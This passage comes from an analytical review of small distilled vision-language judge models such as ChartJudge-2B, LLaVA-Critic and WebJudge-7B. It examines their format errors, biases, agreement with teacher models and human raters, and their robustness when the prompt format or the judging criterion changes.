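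The base model's 3.0% on L2/L3 captions is far below chance, which poor judgment alone can't easily explain. In the earlier study, the researchers found ignored instructions and broken JSON in the weakest judges' replies, and similar failures could explain the low score here. The base model could also score this low by calling nearly every pair a tie, if the references rarely did.

The pointwise errors suggest that most of the unreadable replies were in pairwise comparisons. On L2/L3, the base model's average error was 0.9. Since each unreadable reply adds an error of 5, at most 18% of its replies can have been unreadable, even if all its other scores were perfect. Training had little formatting to fix there, and the error rose to 1.3. On L1, the base model's error was 2.1, so up to 42% of its replies could have been unreadable. The error fell only on this set, where formatting could have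 been a large part of the problem.

The OpenCQA results can be used to estimate how format errors affect accuracy. About 81.1% of the base model's replies were in the right format on the two criteria for which Laskar and colleagues give a figure. If that rate held for all pairwise replies, the base model's 54.0% accuracy means that about 67% of its readable verdicts were correct. The same calculation for the student, using its average format adherence of 95.9%, gives 64%. Both estimates are approximate because the format rates mix pairwise and pointwise replies, but they give no sign that the student compares answers better than its base model when both produce a readable verdict.

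I doubt that formatting explains the whole gain. A second version of the student, trained on prompts that combine two criteria, raised OpenCQA accuracy on factual correctness from 29.1% to 57.7%, but on informativeness only from 69.9% to 75.0%. For formatting to explain this difference, the base model's JSON would have to break mostly when the criterion was factual correctness, which is possible but seems an odd coincidence.

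Laskar and colleagues don't report accuracy among readable replies, or a test in which the base model can output only one of the three allowed verdicts. Either result would settle the question. Developers should try restricting the output before they train anything, because it takes almost no work.

The researchers also fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, which had scored 0% as a chart judge because it never produced a usable reply. Its pairwise accuracy on VisText rose to 55.9% and its format adherence to 77.0%. They attribute the improvement to adapting the model to charts, but any training that taught the format would improve a model that started with no usable replies.

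A different base model might have helped more than the training did. XGen-MM, a general-purpose model with 3.8 billion parameters and no extra training on chart judgments, beats ChartJudge-2B by 10 to 18 points on every set.

### What the reference verdicts are worth

Both reference judges are related to LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best judge in the table. Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic-7B and one of the references, LLaVA-Critic-70B, on the same 113,000 examples. Their main teacher model was GPT-4o, the other reference.

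The effect on the ranking looks small, though. On L2/L3 captions, LLaVA-Critic-7B agrees with the larger LLaVA-Critic on 85.1% of pairs and with GPT-4o on 69.0%, a gap of 16 points. XGen-MM, which has no such connection, shows a 13.5-point gap in the same direction, and on L1 captions both models agree more with GPT-4o. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the references. With GPT-4o as the only reference, LLaVA-Critic-7B drops to third on L2/L3, less than a point behind the leader, and stays first on the other two sets. Laskar and colleagues report only the average over both references for ChartJudge-2B.

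The evidence that the reference judgments match human judgments is weak. In *Judging the Judges*, two of the authors scored 100 answers and differed from GPT-4o by 0.93 points on average and from LLaVA-Critic-70B by 0.81. These are large differences on a scale from 1 to 5. The check covered only scores for single answers, so it provides little evidence about the pairwise verdicts, where ChartJudge-2B does best.

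Laskar and colleagues report that ChartJudge-2B reaches 63.3% accuracy on 896 complex OpenCQA examples, compared with 54.5% for the base model. The result appears under a heading about human-annotated charts and queries, but the accuracy apparently still measures agreement with GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B rather than with people. Two experts selected the examples, but they were asked only to label charts and questions as simple or complex, and they didn't choose the better answer. A complex chart has more than two columns of data, and a complex question needs several steps of reasoning. The 896 examples make up about four-fifths of the OpenCQA test set, which explains why the figures are so close to the overall 61.7% and 54.0%.

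### Why the scores got worse

Laskar and colleagues suggest that the pointwise error rose because Gemini-1.5-Pro uses the scale differently from the reference judges. They add that the student's scores have a positive Spearman correlation with those of larger models, but they don't give its value, so the correlation could be weak.

Balancing the labels may also have contributed, since it lowered the average training score to 3.1 and the reference scores may mostly be 4s. The paper doesn't report their distribution, so this is a guess.

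Whatever the cause, an error of 1.3 is too large for most uses. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would be off by at most 2, and by only 1 whenever the reference was a 2 or a 4. A judge that picked scores at random would be off by 1.4 on average from a reference score of 4. Unreadable replies probably account for only about 0.2 of the student's error, since about 4% of its replies are in the wrong format.

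### Two criteria in one prompt

Asking about several criteria in one prompt saves computation, because the judge processes the chart once instead of once per criterion. To test this, Laskar and colleagues trained a separate version of ChartJudge-2B on 2,827 judgments of Pew charts, each covering both informativeness and factual correctness. The judge must return a JSON list with one entry per criterion. The table compares results on OpenCQA with one criterion in the prompt and with both.

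| Judge | Accuracy, one criterion | Accuracy, both | Error, one criterion | Error, both | Correct format, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartJudge-2B, two-criteria version | 66.4 | 46.9 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (base model) | 49.5 | 22.2 | 1.07 | 2.75 | 44.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (3.8B) | 47.0 | 46.7 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 92.3 |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 66.9 | 44.1 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.8 | 0.0 | 0.64 | 5.00 | 0.0 |

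LLaVA-Critic-7B falls from first place to a score of zero because none of its replies had the right format. One reply, about people who get their news online, correctly gives the chart's figures as 41% for broadband users and 23% for dial-up users, but the parser rejects it because there is extra text around the JSON. A more tolerant parser would not have fixed this reply, because its entry for factual correctness names answer B as the winner while the explanation beside it describes B as wrong. The model seems to have written one entry per answer instead of one per criterion.

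Other failures were purely errors of format. LLaVA-Next, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, gave both verdicts in usable form but left out the list around them, and its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 0.9%. A few lines of code could probably have recovered the verdicts from many of its replies. *Judging the Judges* did use a looser parser for one test after the original had rejected most verdicts.

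The two-criteria student more than doubles its base model's accuracy on the combined prompt, but it only ties with the untrained Phi-3.5-Vision, which also has a much lower pointwise error. Its accuracy on factual correctness is 30.9%, slightly worse than random choice. Its pointwise error on single-criterion prompts is almost twice the base model's, perhaps because 60% of the scores in this training set were 1s or 2s. Combining the criteria lowers the student's pairwise accuracy by nearly 20 points, and Laskar and colleagues don't measure how much computation it saves. Prompting separately for each criterion looks like the better choice unless computation is extremely limited.

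### Removing parts of the training

Laskar and colleagues also trained versions of the student without some of the training data. Pairwise accuracy on OpenCQA fell when they left out the questions Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote for the Pew charts. This makes sense because every OpenCQA prompt contains a question.

A student trained only on pairwise comparisons could no longer score single answers, and one trained only on scores could no longer compare answers. Some of this loss may again be a matter of reply format, since a comparison requires the name of a model and a score requires a number.

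Merging the two specialised students, by averaging their corresponding parameters with equal weights, repaired much of the damage. Merging can work when both models started from the same base, because fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short distance. The merged model is no larger than either original, and it had the best pairwise result of all the versions. A developer who already has a pairwise judge could therefore train a separate scoring judge and merge the two, instead of starting again with mixed data.

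### More bias, from an unknown source

Laskar and colleagues measure position bias by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes, and length bias by checking whether wrong verdicts favour the longer answer. For ChartJudge-2B, they report only the average of the two, 79.5%, up from 63.5% for the base model.

The earlier study gives separate figures for the base model, 55.1% for length bias and 71.9% for position bias. The student's two figures average 79.5%, so they add up to 159. Neither can exceed 100, so each must be at least 59. Length bias therefore rose by at least 3.9 points, while position bias may have risen or fallen.

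The researchers suggest that high bias could be a general weakness of fine-tuned judges, because LLaVA-Critic-7B has it too. That comparison supports the claim only for length bias. LLaVA-Critic-7B has the highest length bias in the earlier study, at 76.4%, but its position bias is among the lowest, at 39.6%.

The student may have inherited the added bias from Gemini-1.5-Pro, but nobody measured Gemini-1.5-Pro's bias on the same pairs, so the experiment can't show this. The bias could also come from the training examples. If GPT-4V's answers were both better and longer than Phi-3's, the student could learn to prefer longer answers even from an unbiased teacher. Label imbalance is a less likely cause of the position bias, since the first answer won only slightly more often than the second. This argument doesn't apply to the two-criteria version, whose training labels favour the first answer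 by 568 to 226.

### Molecular images and instruction following

ChartJudge-2B's performance dropped most sharply when Laskar and colleagues tested it on images other than charts. The test used about 3,000 pairs of captions from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models in Benchmark Biomedical Tasks* (Jahan, Laskar and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.5-Flash described images of molecules. ChartJudge-2B agreed with GPT-4o's choice only 49.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the base model and 90.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

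Laskar and colleagues had raised the possibility of catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning on one task damages abilities the model already had, and they conclude that the student doesn't generalise beyond charts. The drop is large enough to make some forgetting plausible, but the base model's 80.3% is suspiciously high for a model whose chart judgments so often change when the answers are swapped. If GPT-4o preferred one captioning model most of the time and the captions always appeared in the same order, a judge that simply favoured that position would score well. The paper reports neither GPT-4o's split nor whether the order varied. The two captioning models had nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct descriptions, at 22.0 and 21.6, so these don't show whether GPT-4o favoured one. The student's score might also have dropped because it called too many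 pairs ties, which made up 41% of its pairwise training labels.

The judge also did poorly on a chart test, Chart-Instruct-Eval, which contains 400 pairs of answers in which one follows detailed instructions about a chart and the other ignores them. Training raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 36.5%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two allowed verdicts. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.0%.

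Laskar and colleagues argue that briefly fine-tuning the student on new synthetic judgments could adapt it to other subjects, so the molecular result needn't prevent deployment. They didn't test this. Even if it works, each new subject would need its own labels and checks.

### Memory, speed and price

ChartJudge-2B runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the 7-billion-parameter judges need at least 24. On an Nvidia A30, it generates about 110 tokens per second, compared with 63 for the larger judges. Laskar and colleagues put the rent for a suitable cloud machine at $0.30 to $0.50 an hour for the small judge and $0.70 to $0.90 for the larger ones, at July 2025 prices.

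At these speeds, ChartJudge-2B would take about 51 hours to generate the 200,000 judgments in the earlier example, at 100 tokens each, and a 7-billion-parameter judge would take about 88. At the middle of each price range, that would cost about $20 and $70, respectively. These estimates are rough because the speeds are for an A30 and the prices are for other chips. They also leave out the time needed to process the images and prompts.

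The paper's appendix gives very different speeds. On an A100, a faster chip than the A30, it lists 3.7 tokens per second for 2-billion-parameter models and 1.5 for 7-billion-parameter ones. At 3.7 tokens per second, the same job would take about 1,500 hours. Laskar and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so developers should measure speed on their own hardware. The small model is faster in both sets of figures, and its advantage is greatest without a graphics chip, at 2.5 seconds per token compared with 15.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

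Because of the pointwise errors, Laskar and colleagues recommend ChartJudge-2B only for pairwise comparison, for instance between a company's current chart model and its planned replacement. Even for that use, saving about $50 on 200,000 judgments doesn't justify losing 15 to 25 points of accuracy compared with LLaVA-Critic-7B. The smaller judge makes much more sense on hardware that can't hold the larger one.

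## How closely students match teachers and people on familiar evaluations

Laskar and colleagues did not compare ChartJudge-2B with its teacher. Other researchers have compared their students with the teacher, usually on prompts like those in the training data. High agreement with the teacher is weaker evidence that a judge works than it seems, though some of these researchers treat it as the main evidence.

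Suppose a judge can answer only pass or fail. The teacher agrees with people on 80 of 100 items, and the student agrees with the teacher on 80. The student's agreement with people depends on which 20 items it and the teacher disagree about. The student agrees with people on all 100 items if those 20 are the ones the teacher gets wrong, but on only 60 if the teacher is right on all of them. If the student's disagreements are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, its expected agreement with people is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The second term covers items where the teacher is wrong and the student happens to disagree with it.

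If the teacher agrees with people at rate a and the student agrees with the teacher at rate b (both above one half), the student agrees with people at a rate between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. When a is 80%, raising b from 80% to 95% narrows this range from 60–100% to 75–85%. Allowing ties can slightly lower the student's agreement with people, because the student can reject a wrong verdict and still pick another wrong one. If a and b are both 80% and the errors are unrelated, the student agrees with people between 64% and 68% of the time.

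### Agreement with the teacher

LLaVA-Critic dates from 2024, but Xiong and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for it. It isn't a case of pure distillation, because people supplied some of the verdicts in its 113,000 training examples:

| Training examples | Number | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for single answers | 72,782 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs with a winner | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings of each answer |
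| Ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings of each answer |
| Pairs with a winner | 9,400 | Human preferences |
| Pairs with a winner | 5,700 | Human corrections of a model's answer |

People decided 38% of the pairs, or 13% of the whole set. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for every pair after being given the verdict.

To test agreement with the teacher, the researchers collected 14,174 answers from 13 models on seven benchmarks and compared the student's scores with GPT-4o's. The training data doesn't overlap with the benchmarks, but most of the evaluation prompts also appear in training. The table gives the average Pearson correlation on single answers and the average Kendall correlation between the two judges' rankings of the 13 models.

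| Base model | Answers, before training | Answers, after | Model ranking, before | Model ranking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 0.273 | 0.713 | 0.473 | 0.895 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 0.364 | 0.732 | 0.603 | 0.911 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (72B) | 0.634 | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.933 |

The three base models start far apart and finish within 0.041 of each other on single answers. More data didn't help much, since a 7B version trained on 53,000 examples already reached 0.712. Most of what the students learned seems to have been easy to learn. Xiong and colleagues observed that untrained LLaVA-OneVision often repeated the same verdict, such as a 6 on one benchmark and a tie on another. A judge that does this has a correlation near zero however well it interprets the images, and it can improve a lot just by spreading out its scores.

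The 7B student's ranking of 13 models is very close to GPT-4o's. Their Kendall correlation is 0.911, which means they order only three or four of the 78 pairs of models differently. The student's base model orders about 15 pairs differently from GPT-4o.

On single answers, the 7B student's correlation with GPT-4o ranges from 0.510 on one benchmark to 0.940 on another. The low figure could come from the student's errors or from noise in GPT-4o's own scores on that benchmark. Determining which requires a second run of GPT-4o, which Xiong and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

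For *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the teacher, GPT-4V, again. They had it expand 50 handwritten scoring rubrics into 15,000, then write 30,000 instructions with reference answers. For each instruction, GPT-4V wrote five more answers, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback. The 150,000 labels are therefore evenly split across the five scores, but each label is the score its answer was written to deserve, so an answer labeled 2 might deserve a 3.

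The students were LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which also receive the rubric and reference answer when they judge. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4V six times per item, using three runs as the reference and three to measure how well GPT-4V agrees with itself. These are Pearson correlations with GPT-4V's scores:

| Benchmark | Items | 13B base model | 13B student | GPT-4V with itself |
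|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | −0.005 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| VisIT-Bench | 500 | 0.597 | 0.574 | 0.824 |
| Perception-Bench | 500 | 0.505 | 0.832 | 0.870 |
| OKVQA | 500 | 0.548 | 0.653 | 0.795 |
| VQAv2 | 500 | 0.346 | 0.393 | 0.681 |
| TextVQA | 500 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.791 |
| COCO-Captions | 500 | 0.157 | 0.508 | 0.579 |
| NoCaps | 500 | 0.111 | 0.417 | 0.638 |

On LLaVA-Bench, the student agrees with GPT-4V slightly better than two GPT-4V runs agree with each other. This is possible because a student can average out its teacher's noise. If two runs of a teacher correlate at ρ and the noise is purely random, a perfect copy of the teacher's average would correlate at √ρ with a single run. Here that is √0.769 = 0.88, and the student still falls short of it. The benchmark is also small, and the 7B student reached only 0.411 on it.

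Perception-Bench is the most familiar test because GPT-4V generated its instructions and rubrics the same way it generated the training set's. The student comes close to its teacher there. The gaps are much larger on VisIT-Bench, which has many charts and diagrams, and on the three question-answering sets. Lee and colleagues report that training improved agreement on the first three benchmarks at both model sizes. However, for the 13B student on VisIT-Bench, the rank correlations improved but the Pearson correlation fell from 0.597 to 0.574.

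### Agreement with people

Xiong and colleagues compared LLaVA-Critic's judgments with human judgments on two datasets. For the first, they sampled about 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and used the kind of prompts LLaVA-Critic had seen in training. The second was Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, whose prompts were new to LLaVA-Critic. In the table, accuracies are in percent and the scores column gives the Pearson correlation with human scores.

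| Judge | WildVision, with ties | WildVision, without | New prompts, with ties | New prompts, without | New prompts, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 53.1 | 64.0 | 42.6 | 55.0 | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 59.6 | 72.2 | 55.6 | 68.9 | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (base) | 59.4 | 70.8 | 51.3 | 70.1 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 60.5 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 71.5 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 73.4 | 57.7 | 73.6 | 0.439 |

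According to the paper, the 72B student outperforms GPT-4o on WildVision pairs without ties, 73.6% to 73.4%. That is a difference of fewer than four pairs, since 0.2 points would be four pairs out of the full 2,000 and this measure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. Even if the judges had differed on only four pairs and the student had won all four, a sweep by one side or the other would happen by chance one time in eight. With ties included, GPT-4o leads by 1.2 points, which is also too little to separate them, so the two judges appear about equally good on these pairs.

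The 7B student's gain of 8 points over its base model is far too large to be due to chance. At 72B, training added less than 3 points without ties and about 1 point with ties, so the larger base model was already close to GPT-4o before training on the labels.

On the new prompts, the 7B student stays within 5 points of GPT-4o in pairwise comparison, but its correlation with human scores is 0.314, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. The human labels in the training set contributed little to the gain in scoring, since a version trained only on GPT-4o's scores reached 0.311.

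Correlations have bounds like those in the pass-or-fail example. If the student correlates with the teacher at r₁ and the teacher with people at r₂, the student's correlation with people lies within

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Correlations of 0.732 and 0.439 allow the student's correlation with human scores to be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.93. The middle of that range is 0.32, which is what a student would get if its departures from the teacher were uncorrelated with human scores. The 7B student's 0.314 is close to this. But the two input figures come from different benchmarks, and the same calculation gives 0.33 for the 72B student, which reached 0.393, so the match may be a coincidence.

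The gap between the 7B student and GPT-4o depends on the kind of image, which the averages don't show. On COCO photographs, the student's scores correlate with human scores at 0.382, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.396. On images containing text, the student reaches only 0.378, while GPT-4o reaches 0.564. The 72B student learned from the same labels and reached 0.559 on text, so the labels don't explain the gap. The smaller model probably can't read the images well enough to apply what it learned.

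On this benchmark, the base model matters more than the training set. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a correlation with people of 0.158. Training it on the Prometheus-Vision data raised that to 0.213, and training it on the LLaVA-Critic data raised it to 0.228. Training the newer LLaVA-OneVision on the LLaVA-Critic data gave 0.314. GPT-4V scored 0.490 in Chen and colleagues' original study and 0.424 when Xiong and colleagues ran the benchmark again, so differences of a few hundredths between papers mean little.

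Lee and colleagues' human study is much smaller. Nine annotators scored answers to 45 items, 15 from each of three benchmarks. The 13B student's scores had a Pearson correlation with the annotators' scores of 0.639 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.870 on Perception-Bench. (The paper's introduction gives 0.786 for LLaVA-Bench, but that is the student's correlation with GPT-4V.) With only 15 items, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.639 is about 0.19 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. The annotators also rated the student's written feedback as good as or better than GPT-4V's in 58% of comparisons, which suggests that a small model can learn to write plausible critiques even where its scores are less reliable.

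### A lenient measure: ImgEdit-Judge

The way a study counts agreement can affect its results as much as the judge does. In *ImgEdit*, Ye, He and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge edited images, using 200,000 rating records balanced by task and score. The paper doesn't say where these ratings came from, but the teacher was probably GPT-4o, which had rated the edited images in their main dataset and given brief reasons.

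ImgEdit-Judge agrees with people on almost 70% of 60 images, but a score counts as agreement if it is within one point of the human score on a scale of 1 to 5. Two people who picked scores at random would agree 52% of the time by this measure, because 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores are within one point of each other. A judge that gave every image a 3 would get 60% if human scores were spread evenly, and more if they clustered in the middle.

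The standard error on 60 images is about 6 points. ImgEdit-Judge is probably better than random scoring, but these figures aren't enough to establish that it beats giving every image a 3. It also outperformed its base model and GPT-4o-mini in Ye and colleagues' comparison. They didn't include GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the likely teacher's skill the student kept. An error distance or a correlation on the same 60 images would have been more informative.

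### Distilling one step of a judge

WebJudge-7B appears to beat the commercial models it learned from. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built it to help decide whether a web agent (a model that operates a browser) has completed a task such as finding a flight. In their method, a model first lists the task's requirements, then describes each screenshot from the agent's run and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, a model reads the requirements, the agent's actions and the screenshots that scored at least 3, and judges whether the agent succeeded.

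The 7B student, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on data from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It does only the middle step, while a commercial model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, still writes the requirements and gives the verdict. The commercial model therefore runs twice per task instead of once per screenshot, which saves many calls because some agents produce more than 100 screenshots. But the headline agreement measures the student and o4-mini together.

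Across six agents with 300 tasks each, average agreement with human verdicts was 83.6% when GPT-4o did all three steps, 85.7% when o4-mini did them all, and 87.0% when the student did the middle step and o4-mini gave the verdict. People judged 39% of these runs successful, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with them 61% of the time. The relevant comparison is between the last two setups, because o4-mini gave the verdict in both. The student's lead of 1.3 points amounts to about 23 of 1,800 runs.

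The student's lead over o4-mini doesn't come from familiarity with particular agents. Xue and colleagues trained the student on runs from three of the six agents, and its average lead is 0.8 points on those three and 1.9 points on the other three. At the very least, a 7B model seems able to take over sorting screenshots without hurting results on this benchmark.

The results are less favourable on a second benchmark, AgentRewardBench, which has 1,302 runs from five older test suites. Here, GPT-4o gave the verdicts for the student's version. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that people agree with, and recall is the share of true successes that the judge identifies.

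| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o for all steps | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Student for screenshots, GPT-4o for the rest | 75.7 | 58.0 |
| o4-mini for all steps | 82.0 | 47.8 |

Replacing GPT-4o with the student in the middle step raised precision by 2 points and lowered recall by 13. Recall may have fallen because the student discards some screenshots that would have proved success, so they never reach GPT-4o. This tradeoff may be acceptable for choosing training examples, where a false success does more damage than a missed one, but it is a bad one for measuring an agent's success rate.

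Matching or slightly beating the teachers is also a modest target if a better method exists. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists WebJudge-7B at 87.2% on three of the same agents and its own method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reads the browser's network requests, at 97.0%. A network request can clearly show a filter that is hard to see in a screenshot.

Dong and colleagues also tried the original three-step method on their own, broader set of tasks. It agreed with people 71.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 75.1% with o4-mini. People judged only 22% to 30% of the agents' runs successful, depending on the test protocol, so always answering "failure" would have agreed with them 70% to 78% of the time. Dong and colleagues didn't test the 7B version on these tasks, but it relies on the same commercial models for its verdicts, so there is little reason to expect it to do much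 better.

### Human labels instead of a teacher

A developer could also train a judge without a teacher model. *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) trained one from Qwen3-VL-8B on 8,000 human-labelled examples. The judge evaluates models that both interpret and generate images, for instance by answering questions about a generated picture or rating an edit. *Unison* tested the judge's agreement with people on 231 samples across four tasks.

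| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | Unison-Judge (8B) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Understanding guides generation | 0.863 | 0.893 | 0.870 | 0.887 |
| Generation guides understanding | 0.524 | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Self-correction | 0.806 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 0.884 |

Unison-Judge's lead of 0.003 over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to less than one sample, so it gives little support to the paper's claim that Unison-Judge is best. Still, an 8B model that matches much stronger commercial ones is useful. Nearly three quarters of Unison-Judge's improvement comes from the third task, in which a model draws a picture to help it solve a puzzle, such as which colour ends up on top when a flat pattern is folded into a cube. On the first task, the base model was already within 0.02 of both commercial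 judges.

The Unison result shows that for a narrow evaluation, paying people for a few thousand labels is a serious alternative to using a teacher model's labels, and it avoids copying the teacher's mistakes. It doesn't show that human labels are better, because nobody has trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a commercial model's labels for the same tasks. LLaVA-Critic and ImgEdit-Judge needed many times more labels, but they also evaluate different tasks.

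### Using the student to train other models

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA-Critic's verdicts could improve a model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic picked the best and worst to form a training pair. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and repeated the cycle three times.

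| Source of preferences | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B judging its own answers | 98.6 | 66.6 | 3.79 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 97.5 | 64.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic's preferences gave the best results on five of the six benchmarks, including the first two here. But the untrained model's preferences produced most of the same improvement, including 12.6 of the 13.3 points on WildVision-Bench. A judge that is right only somewhat more often than chance can apparently still provide a useful signal, because comparing every pair of answers in both orders and keeping only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers removes many of its mistakes.

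These results are also partly circular. GPT models score all three benchmarks in the table, using evaluation prompts that were also used to train LLaVA-Critic. A model that learns GPT-4o's preferences through the student should score well on them whether or not people prefer its answers. The reward model trained on human preferences did better only on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented details.

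After this training, having LLaVA-Critic pick the best of five answers raised the score on another benchmark, LLaVA-Wilder, from 71.6 to 74.8. The researchers estimate that using GPT-4o for the three training rounds would have cost about $690. That saving alone would hardly justify building a judge for a single project.

### What transfers best

Students seem to learn output format most easily. ChartJudge-2B's replies became much more consistent in format even as its scores moved further from those of the reference judges. The teacher's use of the scale also transfers well. LLaVA-Critic stopped overusing one score, spread its scores much as GPT-4o does, and gave each model an average score close to GPT-4o's. This helps only if the developer wants that teacher's scale.

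Students are more reliable at ranking models than at judging single answers. On WildVision, LLaVA-Critic-7B's Kendall correlation of 0.763 with the human ranking means it orders about 88% of pairs of models correctly, while it picks the right answer in 72% of pairs of answers, excluding ties. Averaging explains most of the difference. In the comparison with GPT-4o, each model has about 156 answers per benchmark, so the random error in its average shrinks by a factor of about 12.

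Distillation explains only part of the good rankings. The untrained 7B model already ordered 86% of the model pairs correctly. Training added 2 points to that figure and 8 points on single answers. A developer who only wants to know which of two very different models people prefer may not need a trained judge.

Student judges are still weakest at verdicts on single items. Training improves these verdicts, and on familiar material they can come close to the teacher's, as in Tu and colleagues' work on generated images. But they fall behind when the image is hard for a small model to read, and this weakness also affects rankings when the models being ranked are nearly equal. WebJudge-7B matched the human annotators in ranking OpenAI's Operator first and Claude 3.7 second. The annotators placed the other four agents within 3 points of each other, with Browser Use second among them, but WebJudge-7B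 ranked it last.

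## What happens when the answer format or the criterion changes

Most of the agreement figures so far come from prompts like those the students trained on. A developer may later want scores from a judge that learned to compare answers, or a verdict on factual accuracy from a judge that learned overall quality. Students often handle such changes badly, partly because of the training loss.

The judge's input contains an image, a question, the answers, and an instruction that names the format and the criterion. If every training example has the same instruction, such as "which answer is better overall?", a student whose output depends on the instruction can have the same loss as one that ignores it. Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, because no training example penalises damage to how the student handles other instructions. The student can therefore end up treating every prompt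 like the one it trained on. This isn't inevitable, because the base model could already follow instructions and light fine-tuning may leave that ability intact.

Naming several criteria during training doesn't teach the student to use them unless the verdict depends on which one the prompt names. Suppose each training pair comes with one of two criteria, completeness or factual accuracy, picked at random, and the teacher would prefer the same answer on both in 90% of pairs. A student that ignores the criterion can match the teacher on all of those pairs and half of the rest, or 95% in total, so using the criterion can improve agreement by at most five percentage points.

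The same limit applies to the loss. Let Y be the teacher's verdict and H the average uncertainty about it. Reading the criterion can lower the cross-entropy on the verdict by at most

$$I(Y;C\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid Z,C)$$

In the example, a student that can't see the criterion has to guess only on the 10% of pairs where the criteria disagree. The most it can gain by reading the criterion is therefore 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, a tenth of what a student gains by replacing guesses with correct verdicts on every pair. Training on the rationale also rewards the student for using the instruction, but mainly to write about completeness, and the student can do that without basing its verdict on completeness.

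### Judges tested on each other's formats

The best-known test of format changes covers only text. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), Hui Huang and colleagues ran four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. Three of the test sets contain pairs of answers, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices for these. Prometheus's test set contains single answers, so the table gives the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and GPT-4's on the in-domain part.

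| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM pairs | PandaLM pairs | Auto-J pairs | Prometheus scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairwise | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairwise | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Pointwise | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | Pointwise | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | |
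| GPT-4 | | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

A new test set in the same format did limited harm. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs. A new format did much more harm, and the two pairwise judges' scores correlated with the reference scores at only about 0.4. Auto-J, the only judge trained on both formats, had the most even results, though it is also nearly twice the size of the pairwise judges.

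Prometheus's 24.6% accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs is worse than guessing, whether or not ties are allowed. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score won, accuracy rose to 54.2%. About 30 points of its deficit therefore came from the pairwise prompt, not from an inability to tell the answers apart. It still trails GPT-4 by another 30 points. Weaker judgment probably explains some of that gap, but scoring answers separately also produces accidental ties.

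None of the four had trained on multi-turn conversations. On MT-Bench they reached 48.7% to 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned these judges into task-specific classifiers. The most direct evidence is that JudgeLM and PandaLM still produced their usual output when asked to explain their reasoning before the verdict. The researchers also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter judges, on the same labels. It came within about a point of a generative judge on the JudgeLM and PandaLM pairs. DeBERTa can't follow written instructions as a chat model can, so high accuracy on familiar pairs evidently doesn't require that ability.

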